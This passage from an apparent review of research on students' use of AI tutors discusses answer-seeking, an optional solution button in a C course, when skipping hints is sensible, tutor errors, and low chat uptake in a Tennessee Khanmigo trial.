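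Seeking an answer is also different from copying an assignment. The paper's abstract describes students pasting in assignment questions word for word, yet its human raters found no sign of dependence on assignment text in 81 per cent of conversations. Automatic scoring greatly overestimated this dependence. For a tool that let medical students practise on past exam questions, it flagged 72 per cent of conversations, while the human raters flagged 7 per cent.

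When students use a tool may affect whether they check its answers. Almost 60 per cent of the semester's use of one biochemistry tutor fell in a single exam week. Even the optional tool with the most evenly spread use had 41 per cent of it in one week. Students' messages also became shorter during assessment periods. A student who asks for an explanation the night before an exam has little time to compare it with a textbook, although the study did not measure how often students checked.

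Strict questioning may provoke more avoidance. The same biochemistry students first used a flexible tutor that would give answers when pressed, then a stricter one that kept asking questions until they showed understanding. Their average resistance score rose from 0.16 to 0.33. But they used the stricter tutor later in the semester, when they were probably more tired and closer to exams.

### What students did when guardrails were optional

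Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, studied how much students want restrictions by letting 885 students in an introductory C programming course switch them off. For one lab, students wrote a function to identify prime numbers and corrected two faulty functions, with help from a chatbot that did not show code. Once they had started a chat, they could press a "See Solution" button to remove this restriction.

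Half of the students never asked for a solution, while 18 per cent did so for one task, 18 per cent for two and 14 per cent for all three. Requests differed between the two faulty functions. The first was supposed to report whether a list contained a repeated value, but its inner loop started at the same position as the outer one, so it compared each item with itself. For this function, 17 per cent of students asked for the solution. The second added up the numbers around a position in a grid and failed at the edges, and 38 per cent asked for its solution.

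Students most often used the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Others were short of time, were curious about other ways to write the program, or admitted that they lacked self-control. One asked the teachers not to "give us the option to be lazy". Among students who didn't use the button, many wanted to learn by solving the problem themselves, some found the hints sufficient, and a few felt that looking would be cheating, even though the course allowed it.

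The design may have pushed students towards the solution button. The software sent the task description to the model when a student asked for a solution, but not when a student asked for a hint. Students who wanted useful hints therefore had to explain the task themselves, and earlier cases show that beginners find this difficult. The lab counted for very little of the course mark, so students might use the software differently on a larger assignment.

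Students who used the button for all three tasks averaged 66 per cent on supervised exams, compared with 72 or 73 per cent for everyone else. Weaker students are more likely to get stuck, so this gap does not show that seeing solutions harmed learning. Of the small group who started on the first day, 35 per cent used the button. About half of the other students used it whether they started early or late, so last-minute work did not explain the choice.

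The solutions could also be wrong. One student commented that the "solution wasn't always accurate", but Kapoor and colleagues did not count the errors or how many students noticed them. The tool let students run their code against the instructor's tests, which gave them an independent way to detect a faulty solution they had pasted in.

### When skipping a hint is sensible

Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing a hint is not necessarily bad for learning, because it often means that the student has a different goal from the tutor. They draw on research on help-seeking, which distinguishes instrumental help, just enough to let learners continue the task themselves, from executive help, which does the task for them. A direct question can seek either kind. For example, a student who understands how to search a grid but has forgotten how to declare one in C needs a line of syntax, and three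 guiding questions would only delay them. Asking for the whole function before reading the task, however, is a request for executive help.

Several cases fit this argument. Some students in the C course looked at a solution after finishing their own, to compare the two. The medical students who asked for question after question were using their tool as its designers intended, although it had the lowest score for exploration in Kobler and colleagues' study. A student may also have worked on a problem for hours before opening the chat, which the transcript will not show.

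Uptake is also a poor goal because the tutor can be wrong. In the earlier example, GPT-3.5's hint was to remove a brace that did not exist. A student who looked for the brace would count as taking up the hint, while one who ignored the hint and returned to the code would count as bypassing it. Researchers need to know whether a tutor's hints were correct before they can judge whether students respond well to them.

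At least one experiment found that students did better with fewer restrictions. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook to prepare for a test with a financial incentive. Some also had an AI tutor throughout, and others could use it only after a period of reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first.

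This doesn't mean teachers should remove every restriction. The students who said they had been lazy were not describing a sensible learning goal, and the earlier experiment with secondary-school students found that free access lowered exam marks. A compromise is to delay the solution instead of withholding it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that a tutor could offer one to students who remain stuck for a long time. The tutor could also ask students to predict the result of the code before showing it, so that they have something to compare with the answer, though none of these trials tested that.

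### Access to a tutor without much tutoring

The largest of these trials shows how little students may use a tutor even when a school sets aside time for it. Oreopoulos and Low studied remedial mathematics in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two grades to practise on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which gave hints and asked questions without supplying answers. The remaining grades had their usual remedial lessons, many of which also used practice software.

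Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more over a school year. Taking part for the whole second year had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations. These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the extra practice may account for all of them.

Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of the days they practised, and messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the chat open automatically in January 2026, with no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it.

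These pupils were novices who needed help, and some may not have known what to ask. Oreopoulos and Low report that Khan Academy's leaders similarly concluded that students often struggled to put their questions into words. A smaller companion experiment in the same district randomly varied whether students had to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. The AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

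Students may use an AI tutor more if their instructor has tailored it to the course. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers several kinds of assistants, including a partner for Python labs that explains errors without writing graded code and a pre-class quiz in which students explain their answers.

The Tennessee trial cannot isolate the effect of wrong answers, because the chosen grades differed from the others in software, practice and access to a tutor. Pupils who rarely write to a tutor rarely see its mistakes, so a trial with little use could show no harm from hallucination even if each false answer greatly harmed the pupil who received it.
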